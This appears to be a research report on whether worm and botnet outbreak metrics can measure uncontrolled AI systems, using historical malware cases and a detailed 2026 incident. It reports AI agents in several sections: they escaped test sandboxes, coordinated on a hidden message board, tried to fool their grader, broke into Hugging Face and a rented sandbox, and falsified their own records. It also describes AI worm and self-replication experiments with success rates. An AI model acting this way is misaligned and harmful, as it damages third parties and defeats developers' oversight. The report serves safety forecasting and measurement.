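# Malware outbreak metrics and uncontrolled AI systems: which measures carry over and which break down

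## What outbreak metrics measure and what an uncontrolled AI system is

Malware outbreak metrics measure how many machines hostile software has infected, how fast it spreads, how much of it defenders can see, and how long it survives attempts to remove it. Security researchers developed them for worms and botnets. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help. A botnet is a set of infected machines, called bots, that an operator controls. The bots usually get their instructions from a command server, which is a machine or web address the operator controls. A takedown is an attempt by police, companies or researchers to end an outbreak by seizing servers, accounts or machines.

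People who write forecasting questions about AI have good reason to want such numbers. A forecasting question asks whether an event will happen by a stated date, for example "Will an AI system run for 30 days outside its developer's control before 2029?" Forecasters give probabilities, and someone later resolves the question by ruling yes or no under criteria that its author fixed in advance. Resolution requires an observable, which is a fact that a named party can record and a third party can check. "Outside its developer's control" is not an observable as it stands. A count such as "at least 1,000 infected machines" comes much closer, and security firms already publish such figures.

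### A worm that its author could not recall

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, which then joined a little over 60,000 computers. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was, and he meant the worm to spread widely while using little computing time and drawing no attention. To keep copies from piling up, he had the worm check each machine for an existing copy. An administrator could have defeated that check by faking the answer, so Morris made the worm copy itself one time in seven even if the machine reported a copy. That ratio was far too high, because machines received the check so often that copies accumulated until many computers slowed to a standstill or crashed.

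Morris could not call the worm back because it accepted no commands. He phoned a friend at Harvard, who at 3:34 the next morning anonymously posted instructions for stopping it. According to *The Internet Worm Incident*, by the Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1991), the overloaded network delayed that message by well over 24 hours. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue ended the outbreak instead, by taking apart captured copies and publishing fixes. The fixes also travelled slowly, since some sites had disconnected from the network to quarantine themselves. Years later, Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* called the worm the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

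The measurements from 1988 are poor. Spafford gives no total more exact than "thousands of machines", and he compiled his chronology from personal mail, mailing lists and newsgroup posts, warning that some of the clocks were wrong. The best local figure in it comes from SRI, a research institute in California, where staff shut down more than 120 machines and found between a third and a half of them infected. The worm did contain something like a counter. About once in every 15 infections, it was supposed to send a one-byte message to a machine at Berkeley, where a monitoring program could have read the sender's address. A coding error kept any message from going out, and Spafford could not tell whether Morris had planned a real reporting channel or a feint to throw suspicion on Berkeley. Later botnets had working channels, because bots have to contact a command server for instructions, and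 defenders learned to monitor that traffic.

### The four metrics

- An infection count is the number of machines or network addresses that malware has infected, either over a whole period (the cumulative count) or at one moment (the live population).
- A spread rate is the number of new infections in a given time, or for each machine already infected.
- Sinkhole visibility is the part of an outbreak that defenders can see from a sinkhole, a server of their own that takes over a command address and records the machines that call it.
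- Persistence after takedown is how long, and in what numbers, malware keeps running once someone has tried to stop it.

All four start from the fact that one person's machine, called a host, is running a program that someone else put there. Ordinary malware sits entirely on the machine it has infected, so it is easy to say what the program is and which host it is on.

### What an AI agent consists of

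An AI agent consists of weights, a harness and hardware, which can be in different places. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and they do nothing by themselves. The harness is the program that lets the model use tools and act over many steps. It sends the model a text describing the task and everything that has happened so far, carries out the next step the model returns, adds the result to the text and sends it again. The amount and kind of hardware a system occupies is its compute footprint.

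Over a long task, the text in this loop grows until it confuses the model or no longer fits. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* describes the remedy. The main loop asks only for a general description of the next step, then starts a second loop with a fresh text to carry out that step. The second loop can start further loops, so an agent that looks like one from outside may be dozens of short-lived agents.

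A stored copy is a set of weights and a harness saved on a disk, whether or not they are running. An instance is one running agent, with its own task, memory and stream of actions. One set of weights in a data centre can serve many instances at once, while each instance's harness runs in a second location and acts on machines in a third.

Copying such a system is harder than copying a worm. The first piece of the Morris worm to reach a new machine was 99 lines of code, and the machine's owner unknowingly supplied the computing power. *RepliBench*, a set of self-replication tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts a copy as made when a new machine is serving the weights and running the agent script. According to AISI, an agent replicating in the wild would have to obtain its own weights, deploy itself on new machines, find the money or computing power to run there, and keep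 its access without coming back under human control. Finding money or computing power has almost no counterpart in the malware record, because worms and bots run on computers that other people have paid for.

### Four situations

In this report, an uncontrolled AI system is one that keeps operating against the will of those entitled to stop it, or without their knowledge. This covers several quite different situations. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a rogue deployment as one in which the developer's safety measures are absent, and separates deployments inside the developer's data centre from those on hardware the developer does not control. Slightly finer distinctions are useful for measurement.

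One case is an unauthorised agent running inside the developer's own systems. For example, an agent that does AI research and has access to the weights could start a second, unmonitored agent. Redwood suspects that developers may find this harder to prevent than theft of the weights, because limiting how much data can leave the building doesn't stop it. It is easier to end, though at some cost, because the developer knows where the data centre is and can shut all of it down. No machine outside the company changes, so all four outbreak metrics would read zero.

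Agents can also reach outside systems while still running on the developer's hardware. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that escaped isolation during a test and got into another AI company's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case, which OpenAI had disclosed a day earlier, of an unreleased model that left its sandbox (a sealed-off test computer) and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The hardware may not all be the developer's, however. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI also acted against real people and organisations while AISI was testing them. When an outside tester launches the agents, one organisation may hold the weights and another may run the harness, and either could end the run.

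A self-hosted copy is a larger step, because the weights have left the developer's systems and run on servers that someone, or the system itself, rents. The copy may never break into another machine after that. The cloud company sees a paying customer, and the developer has no way to observe the copy.

Copies of an AI system on hacked machines most closely resemble a botnet. Each machine has an owner who did not consent and might notice. Most of what researchers know about counting infections would at least be relevant.

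By autumn 2026, the public record covered only the first half of this range. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) sorts incidents by the kind of act rather than location, and writes that breaking in and breaking out have both happened while full escape remains hypothetical. The situations most like a malware outbreak therefore have no known cases, and anyone who proposes a metric for them is arguing from analogy.

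### Who released it, and who directs it

An AI-driven worm uses a language model to choose its attacks. Researchers have built such worms in laboratories, and a criminal could release one. The owners of the infected machines would lose control of them, but a person would have chosen the worm's aim and might still be able to stop it. A self-directed system, by contrast, acts on aims that no person gave it, or by means that its operators had ruled out.

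A program can be out of control without being self-directed, and the reverse is also possible. The Morris worm was out of its author's control within hours, but it was never self-directed, because it did only what Morris had written, including the mistake. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 directed themselves while still pursuing the task they had been set, at least at first on a company's own computers, but they used means that no one had authorised. Commentators disagreed about what to call that. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom disputes the discussion that followed, which included an article whose headline denied that the models had gone "rogue", and calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far. Because both sides were describing the same events, a forecasting question that depended on the word "rogue" would have left its resolver to settle the argument.

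An infection count also doesn't show whether an AI system is uncontrolled. The count would be the same whether a thousand machines were infected by a criminal's AI-driven worm or by a system that nobody sent.

### The argument from precedent

The case for borrowing outbreak metrics is seldom set out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. Software has outlived its makers' control before.
2. Outbreak metrics recorded this reliably.
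3. An uncontrolled AI system would leave the same kind of trace.
4. So questions about uncontrolled AI systems can use the same metrics.

Outbreak metrics are useful for forecasting uncontrolled AI systems because they already exist, people with no stake in AI collect them, and the history of past outbreaks gives forecasters a starting point. They also let a resolver settle a question without deciding what a system's goals were.

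The Morris worm shows that software can escape its author's control, but it is weaker evidence for the claim about reliable records. There was no reliable count of infections in 1988. Later counts were better, but they depended on instruments such as sinkholes, which work because of how botnets happen to communicate. An instrument that is reliable for one kind of malware has to be shown to be reliable again for a new kind of system.

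The argument depends mainly on the claim that an AI system would leave the same kind of trace, and the 1988 case casts doubt on that claim. Administrators at Berkeley found the worm because they noticed an unusual load on a machine. At the University of Utah, the load average, a measure of how many processes are waiting to run, reached 100 on a machine of a type that normally stays below 10. Morris had not intended this. He had misjudged one ratio, which made the worm conspicuous and also caused him to lose control of it. If he had chosen a better number, he might still have been unable to recall the worm, but far fewer people would have known it was there. Loss of control and visibility coincided by accident in that outbreak, so it doesn't show that they always occur together.

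### Three conditions for carrying a metric over

A malware metric can carry over to AI if there is a definite unit to count, someone can observe that unit, and the resulting number tracks loss of control.

Analysts disagreed about the unit to count even in 1988. Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis, who had analysed the program at MIT, called it a virus, and Spafford points out that their biological analogy only works if the internet as a whole is the infected host. He preferred the ordinary meaning, in which each computer is a host, and warned against taking terms from another discipline to describe events in computing. This choice changes the count from one infected host to thousands. An AI system could be counted by stored copies, instances or hosts, among other units, and these three counts can differ by orders of magnitude.

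Victims at universities, laboratories and military sites could all see the worm, and they had every reason to share information about it. Spafford's own mailing list grew to more than 300 recipients. When an unauthorised agent runs inside a developer's systems, only the developer can see it, and a count of such agents would embarrass the developer. A cloud company could in principle see a self-hosted copy, but it would first need a reason to investigate a paying customer.

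Tracking loss of control is the hardest condition for a metric to meet, and the easiest to forget because malware infection counts meet it automatically. Once the Morris worm had infected a machine, neither the machine's owner nor Morris controlled it, so more infected machines meant more control lost. The number of running AI instances doesn't track control in this way. A developer may be able to stop every one of a million instances, but a single copy on a rented server that nobody can find is a complete loss of control. Redwood imagines a rogue deployment with ten graphics processors for an hour, and thinks that could be enough for thousands of unmonitored actions aimed at finding somewhere more permanent to run. This deployment would add only one or two machines to an infection count, if it was counted at all.

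## Infection counts and the problem of what to count as one AI

The obvious unit for counting ordinary malware infections is the infected computer, but researchers can seldom observe the computers themselves. They instead record traffic from network addresses. An address identifies an internet connection at a given moment, and different machines may use it on different days. Most published botnet sizes are counts of addresses or estimates based on those counts.

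### How addresses distort a count

Internet providers assign addresses to their customers temporarily, sometimes for only a few hours. A computer that gets a new address every day appears seven or eight times in a week's log, which inflates the infection count. The count can also be too low, because in most homes and offices a router sends everyone's traffic out under a single public address, so an office with 50 infected computers can look like one infection. How far the two errors offset each other depends on the practices of particular providers and offices, and the person counting usually doesn't know them.

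Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details, gave researchers a rare chance to measure both errors. Its operators had neglected to register some of the web addresses that their bots would later contact for orders. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009), in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, registered those addresses and received the bots' reports for ten days. Each report included an identifier computed from the hard disk's model and serial number, so the team could count machines as well as IP addresses.

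In 2,079 cases, however, reports with the same identifier disagreed about things that should not change, such as the operating system. The team therefore combined the identifier with four other fields and counted 182,914 machines. They subtracted 40 that looked like other researchers' test machines and 74 that had sent requests no real bot would send, which left 182,800.

Over the same ten days, 1,247,642 addresses contacted the server, almost seven for every bot. One machine used 694 of them. The number of addresses per bot varied by country, from 2.9 in the United States to more than 13 in Germany. Italy and Germany had the most infections when counted by address, but the United States had the most when counted by machine, and Germany had fewer than half as many. Counting addresses would have undercounted one group of 9,336 bots, which shared addresses and reached the server through only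 2,753 of them.

The error in using addresses to count bots depends on how long the count runs. Torpig's bots connected every 20 minutes, and over an hour the number of addresses exceeded the number of bots by little more than 1%. Over a day the two differed by 36.5%. An address count is therefore quite accurate over an hour but may be nearly useless over a month.

### Cumulative counts and live populations

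Even if researchers could count machines perfectly, they would still have to decide which ones to include. Stone-Gross and colleagues saw 182,800 infected machines over ten days, but only about 49,000 were typically online at once. More than three quarters of the machines had appeared within the first 48 hours, and few new ones appeared after that, but new IP addresses kept appearing throughout the ten days, at an average of 4,690 an hour. Anyone tracking only the total number of addresses would have concluded that the botnet was growing steadily.

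The gap between cumulative and live counts can be much wider. Rajab, Monrose and colleagues (2007), in *Large Botnets May Not Be So Big After All*, tracked botnets that were controlled through chat servers. The cumulative counts could exceed 100,000 infections, while the live populations were normally a few thousand. The researchers attributed this to the chat servers' limited capacity and to how quickly bots came and went.

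Their counts also differed by identifier, but in the opposite direction from Torpig's. *One Botnet to Rule Them All* (2007), another part of the same study, totals 1,153,371 bots by user name across all the botnets tracked, but only 426,279 by address. Neither total allows for machines that belonged to several botnets at once. Addresses gave far too high a count for Torpig but the lower of two doubtful counts for the chat botnets, so there is no general rule for whether to adjust an address count up or down.

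Counts of the Blaster worm, which spread among Windows computers in August 2003, differed even more. During the outbreak, the SANS Internet Storm Center's *Blaster Worm Update* reported that the Center was tracking more than 150,000 infected machines. According to Microsoft figures reported by TechSpot, more than 16 million computers that connected to the company's update service were infected, and about 8 million of those used the removal tool it released in January 2004. Even the 8 million figure is over 50 times the Storm Center's count.

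Both organisations may have counted correctly. The Storm Center tracked machines whose attacks reached its sensors in the first days of the outbreak, while Microsoft inspected computers directly over several months, including some that caught the worm long after August. A forecasting question on whether Blaster would infect a million computers would have resolved no on the Storm Center's count and yes on Microsoft's, and its author might not have noticed the problem until the counts came in.

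### Correcting for changed addresses

Researchers knew about these errors but mostly kept counting addresses. Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, found 14 papers since 2004 that estimated botnet sizes. Eleven relied entirely on the number of addresses seen within a fixed period, most often 24 hours, although many providers reassign addresses faster than that.

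Their own method, CARDCount, estimates how many addresses one machine would use up during the observation. Suppose a provider lends each address for a time d, and researchers watch for a time T. A loan overlaps with the observation if it begins at any point from d before the start until the end, a span of d + T. Averaged over that span, the overlap is d × T / (d + T). Dividing T by this overlap gives the expected number of addresses per machine, which simplifies to 1 + T/d. The estimate is then:

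machines = addresses × d / (d + T)

If a machine gets a new IP address every day, it will usually appear under eight addresses in a week of observation, because the week begins and ends partway through a lease.

Real providers lend addresses for varying lengths of time. CARDCount therefore averages d / (d + T) over the measured loans in each network, then adds up the results with a margin of error. The measurements come from small probes in thousands of networks that record when their own addresses change. Böck and colleagues estimate that, over 28 days of data, CARDCount was 51.6% more accurate than the best earlier methods for the Hajime botnet and 69.1% more accurate for Mirai.

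To see what the method corrects, suppose ten computers stay infected for a week. Six are in an office and share one permanent public IP address. The other four are in separate homes, and their provider gives each home a new address every midnight. All four home computers go online at some point every day. At noon on Monday, the six office computers and two of the home computers are running.

| What someone counts | Result |
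|---|---|
| Machines infected during the week | 10 |
| Addresses seen during the week (1 + 4 × 7) | 29 |
| Machines running at noon on Monday | 8 |
| Addresses visible at noon on Monday | 3 |

A headline could give the size of this botnet as 29, ten or eight without an arithmetical mistake. CARDCount estimates 28 × 1/8 = 3.5 machines from the 28 home addresses, close to the true four. It counts the office's permanent address as slightly less than one machine, for a total of about 4.5. The formula has no term for shared addresses, so it misses five of the six office computers.

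### What could count as one AI

That example had ten machines, and a true number of Torpig infections existed even if no one could find it. It is much less clear that a true number exists for AI systems. Someone could count stored copies, instances, hosts, accounts (the logins under which an instance acts or pays) or task runs (single attempts at one assignment).

Counts of these units can easily differ. One instance can use several accounts to run commands on dozens of hosts. A task run often has a single instance, but OpenAI lets models in some of its runs delegate work to other agents, so one run can contain several instances. The best-documented case in which these differences mattered is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

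### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve that way. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, but all the agents could fetch software from the same internal package store. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving each other notes in that store in May. On 4 July heavy agent traffic took the store down. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July.

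The most detailed account of the following week is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to reconstruct what the agents had done.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents but has not published the exact number. Late on 8 July, an agent that had found its task impossible posted a request for help in the package store, where other agents would see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, on what METR calls the message board. On the morning of 9 July, a new agent arrived with the same task and a far larger computing budget. It took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to others, and hundreds of agents were soon looking for ways to fool the program they believed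 would grade them. That morning, agents also gained control of a sandbox outside OpenAI that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented, and they later used it as their base.

Agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought its systems might hold information about the grading. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face logins on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files, and at around 16:00 UTC another agent ran its own commands on the company's machines. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within the day. In all, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

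By the early hours of 12 July the agents had spread into several of Hugging Face's internal systems. At about 01:30, a large fraction of them stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR had identified as the main coordinators were gone by early that day. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process killed the runs. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI publicly identified them as its own on 21 July.

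### From one agent to 700

The attack first appeared much smaller to outside observers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous agent system working through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and cited more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's fuller timeline from late July, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), refers to "the agent" in the singular. A month later, when METR published its findings, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted 700 attackers with the one or two previously assumed. The programmer Simon Willison considered the size of the swarm the biggest revelation in METR's report.

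Hugging Face had counted actions rather than agents, so it had not miscounted. It recovered about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 clusters, from between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The company rebuilt this record from logs on the rented sandbox that the agents used as a base, and matched it against its own records. In the sandbox logs, 700 agents taking turns would probably look much like one very busy agent. Counting IP addresses fails in the same way when many infected computers in an office share one connection.

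The action count also has problems. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. More than a quarter came before 11 July, when the attack began according to METR, because Hugging Face included the agents' escape and preparations. Dividing 17,600 by 700 gives 25 actions per agent, but that average means very little because the log came from one outside sandbox and the agents did most of their work elsewhere.

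### What the investigators could see

METR's figures are the best available, but they also depend on choices about what to include. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the board's location and supplied 1,196. Any agent that helped without touching the board would be missing from that set. Excluding overlap, the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts.

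Counting the messages required similar decisions. OpenAI's copy of the relevant part of the package store contained about 20 million entries. Roughly 1.2 million of them began with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages on the board. Most of these were fragments, because agents had cut some 6,000 files into more than a million pieces. Once reassembled, these same 1.2 million entries came to a little over 70,000 messages and files.

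To test their coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. Because individual transcripts had gaps, they could see only a bit over 90% of that activity. METR also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified parts of their own records. These were all small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases.

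There was too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. The investigation also covered events only up to 13 July. Agents continued to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, and a later set of agents rediscovered the board, so a count with a later closing date would have been higher.

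These gaps could change the totals somewhat, but none would bring 700 down to one or two. It is harder to decide when two agents should count as one. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a successor with the same task, and METR counts them as two agents. Technical resets sometimes returned an agent's memory to an earlier state, but METR still counts it as the same agent. Names on the board were of limited help because any agent could post under any name, and one admitted to impersonating another by accident. The investigators first doubted whether each name belonged to a single agent, and became confident only once they could trace nearly every message to a transcript.

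One could also reasonably count the whole group as one system, just as a company with many members counts as one company. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents as having built an organisation with a sprawling hierarchy. On that view, Hugging Face was right to use the singular, though not for the reason it had at the time.

### One incident, many totals

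The published figures for the incident, arranged by unit, range from zero to tens of thousands:

| Unit | Total | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies known to have left OpenAI | 0 | no known case |
| Models involved | 2 | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face logins that one agent found | 14 | OpenAI |
| Administrator accounts that agents created inside OpenAI | 22 | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face workers that ran agents' commands | 41 | OpenAI |
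| Instances that joined the attack | about 700 | METR |
| Instances that used the message board | about 1,200 | METR |
| Task runs launched | tens of thousands | METR |

Several rows would change under a slightly different definition. METR mentions two working logins, while OpenAI lists 14. METR counts each transcript as one task run, but OpenAI started them in a few large batches, so counting each batch as a run would give a single-digit number. The split between the two models also depends on the unit. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one OpenAI had released to the public, produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts from the board search, or about 10%. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes only about 5% of the activity to it in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

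### Which unit deserves a threshold

A question might ask whether at least 1,000 AI agents will take part in an unauthorised attack before 2027. In late July 2026, this incident would have pointed to no, because there was evidence of only one agent. The event itself had not changed after METR's report, but it would then have pointed to yes if using the board counted as taking part, and to no if only carrying out the attack counted.

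Instances are the natural unit for describing how the agents organised themselves, but a poor unit for a threshold. To count them, METR needed OpenAI's invitation, over a thousand internal transcripts and about $400,000 worth of model usage, so no outsider could have done it. Developers also set the number of instances when they decide how to divide up a job, so the count might pass a threshold of 1,000 only because the software design changed. Task runs have the same weakness. Companies can log accounts more easily, but an agent can create 20 in an afternoon, and a resolver learns very little from a login that an agent finds and never uses.

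A large threshold makes no sense for stored copies, because ten copies on one disk are no worse than one. Only the step from zero to one copy outside the developer's reach matters, so the measure only needs to record whether such a copy exists.

The host comes closest to being a suitable unit for a threshold, if the question counts only machines on which an AI system ran commands without the owner's permission. Such a machine has an owner outside the AI company who can examine it and confirm or deny what happened. However, OpenAI's 41 Hugging Face workers were software containers, and many containers can share one physical computer, so a company could double the count by reorganising its servers. Counting separate owners avoids this problem, because Hugging Face is one victim however it arranges its machines, and the Modal customer whose sandbox the agents took over is another.

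Any such threshold should be low, perhaps two or three owners, because it is meant to show that a system got into machines it had no right to use. It can't measure how many AIs there were. Like any infection count, it would also miss an agent that stays inside its developer's data centre or rents its own server.

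## Spread rates

Two infection counts taken at different times give a spread rate, which forecasters can use to estimate how large an outbreak will become. A rate can be accurate even if both counts are wrong. If defenders see only a tenth of the infected machines each time, their count will still double when the true number does. Worm researchers also have a mathematical theory of spread rates, so each of its assumptions can be checked against AI systems.

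### The logistic model of worm growth

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived a simple model to explain the Code Red worm of 2001. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines on the internet and a the fraction of them that the worm has infected. At the start of the outbreak, each infected machine finds and infects K others per hour. Later, many of the machines it finds already have the worm, so it infects only K × (1 − a) per hour. There are N × a infected machines, so the number of new infections in a short time dt is:

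N × da = (N × a) × K × (1 − a) × dt

New infections are therefore proportional to the number of infected machines times the share still vulnerable. Dividing both sides by N and dt gives the logistic equation, which also describes a disease that spreads by random contact in a fixed population:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Its solution is an S-shaped curve:

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

Here t is the time in hours, and T is the moment when the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines. Long before T, growth is exponential because nearly every target is still available. New infections peak at T, at a rate of N × K / 4 per hour, and the curve flattens long after T because the worm has almost nothing left to infect.

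The doubling time is how long the infected population takes to double during the exponential phase. It equals ln 2 / K, or about 0.69 / K, so a K of 1.8 per hour gives a doubling time of 23 minutes.

The reproduction number is the average number of machines that one infected machine infects before someone cleans it, when nearly all the others are still vulnerable. It equals K times the average time a machine stays infected. If K is 1.8 per hour and owners take ten hours to clean their machines, the reproduction number is 18. If they take half an hour, it is 0.9, and the outbreak dies out because each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average. Staniford and colleagues assumed that infected machines stay infected, so their model gives a doubling time but no reproduction number.

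For a worm that tries internet addresses at random, K depends on how many addresses each infected machine tries and how many of them belong to vulnerable machines. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so:

K = attempts per hour × N / 4.3 billion

This formula makes it possible to check published spread rates against other measurements of the same worm.

### Code Red

Code Red infected web servers that ran Microsoft software with a particular flaw. In the first version, from mid-July 2001, the random number generator mistakenly started from the same values on every machine, so all copies tried the same addresses in the same order. New copies mostly retried addresses that earlier ones had already tried, so the worm spread linearly and reached few machines. A corrected version began to spread on 19 July. It used the same flaw and could infect the same machines, but each copy tried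 different addresses, so the worm spread exponentially.

Moore, Shannon and claffy's *Code-Red* reports more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak. Staniford and colleagues fitted their model to the attempts that reached the Chemical Abstracts Service each hour. They counted attempts rather than distinct addresses because a newly infected machine takes a while to reach any particular site, so an address count lags behind the outbreak. Their fit gave a K of 1.8 per hour and a T of about 17:00 UTC. The worm had found most of its targets by midnight UTC, when it stopped spreading as programmed.

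Other published figures for the same day are slower. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes, which implies a K of about 1.1. A slide presentation, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, gives a doubling time of about 40 minutes and a rate of about six attempts a second per infected machine. But that rate, with 359,000 vulnerable machines, implies a K of 1.8, which supports the shorter doubling time above.

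The timing of the outbreak also favours a doubling time of 23 minutes (K = 1.8) over 37 minutes (K = 1.1). The corrected version appeared at about 10:00 UTC. Starting from a single machine and doubling every 23 minutes, it would have reached the halfway point in about seven hours, almost exactly when Staniford and colleagues place it. At 37 minutes per doubling, it would have needed more than eleven hours, unless its author started with 100 machines or more. The peak rate is less decisive, because the measured peak fell between the 2,700 new infections a minute expected at the faster rate and the 1,700 or so expected at the slower one, and one of the monitors lost its data at around that time.

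Estimates of K for one of the best-recorded worms therefore differ by a factor of about 1.6. Growth compounds the difference, so after five hours one infected machine becomes about 8,100 at the faster rate and about 280 at the slower one.

Code Red also shows that an outbreak's speed is an unreliable guide to its size. When the worm became active again on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues measured a K of about 0.7. Since the code was unchanged, they inferred that a little under 40% as many machines were vulnerable as in July. Moore and colleagues recorded about 275,000 infected addresses on the first day of this second outbreak, 77% of the July figure. Owners had certainly patched some machines since July, but the two measurements imply very different numbers of patched machines.

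### Slammer

Slammer, which infected Microsoft database servers on 25 January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red, which had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply before sending itself. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that infected a vulnerable machine on arrival, so each copy could send packets as fast as its internet connection allowed, averaging about 4,000 a second early in the outbreak. At that rate, with 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula for K predicts a doubling time of about ten seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured 8.5 seconds and found that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

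The logistic model matched the data for only about the first 40 seconds. After roughly three minutes, the worm's copies were together making more than 55 million infection attempts a second, and that rate stopped rising because they had filled the available network connections. New copies had to compete with old ones for bandwidth, so growth slowed before the worm had run out of machines to infect.

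Moore and colleagues could measure Slammer's scanning rate better than the number of machines it infected. They saw 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour but treated this as a minimum, because mistakes in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from ever trying the addresses the researchers were monitoring. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could.

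### What the model assumes

The logistic model worked for Code Red, and briefly for Slammer, because both worms met four conditions. Each worm exploited the same single flaw throughout its outbreak. The set of machines with that flaw hardly changed during the outbreak. Copies picked their targets at random, so every vulnerable machine was equally likely to be next. Every copy spread automatically.

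Ordinary malware had broken some of these conditions by the end of 2001. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that appeared in August, was more likely to target addresses close to the machine it was on, which Staniford and colleagues found significantly harder to model. Nimda, in September, is thought to have used at least five different ways of spreading. Two experiments in 2026 tested worms that broke the conditions much more thoroughly.

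### The Toronto and Cambridge experiment

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm inside a sealed virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm used a freely available model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor (GPU). The researchers had planted at least one weakness on every machine and installed no defensive software. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time starting a single agent and leaving it alone for seven days.

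On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains ran to seven generations, and the average was 5.1. Individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time, and the failures were mostly due to mistakes in the code the model wrote. The network totals are higher because other copies retried machines where the first attempt had failed. Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a copy 88% of the time, but it used tools that the researchers had built for this step after finding that the model often made installation errors.

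Growth was linear at first and then slowed as the remaining machines became harder to take over, so a doubling time does not describe it well. A doubling time can be calculated from two points on any growing curve, including a straight line. Here, the increase from one agent to about 21 in seven days is 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours. Using that figure to project a second week in a larger network would predict more than 400 copies, while continuing the straight line would give about 40.

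Exponential growth requires each new copy to add as much attacking capacity as the last one did. The design of the experiment may have prevented this. Guan and colleagues had all copies send their requests to a shared pool of models so that they could run several networks at once on 30 GPUs. If such a pool can support C attempts an hour and a fraction p of them succeed, there are p × C new infections an hour regardless of the number of copies, so the total grows linearly. Slammer's copies shared network bandwidth in a similar way. Growth may also have been linear because copies reserved targets to avoid duplicating each other's work, or because a network of 33 machines has room for only five doublings.

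Because of the shared pool, the main runs also didn't test whether the worm could install its own model on new hardware. The researchers tested that separately with GPUs attached to the machines, and the installation worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. They warn that the spread times in the main runs may be optimistic. They also checked the machines directly, since a worm that can rewrite its own code can produce unreliable logs.

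### The Palisade experiment

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the research group Palisade measured how often and how quickly a model could make one copy. An agent had to break into one target server, transfer a set of weights and a harness, and start the model there. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The results below are for the first target, and the last column counts refusals as failures.

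| Model | Successes / attempts not refused | Success rate | Rate counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 / 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 / 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |
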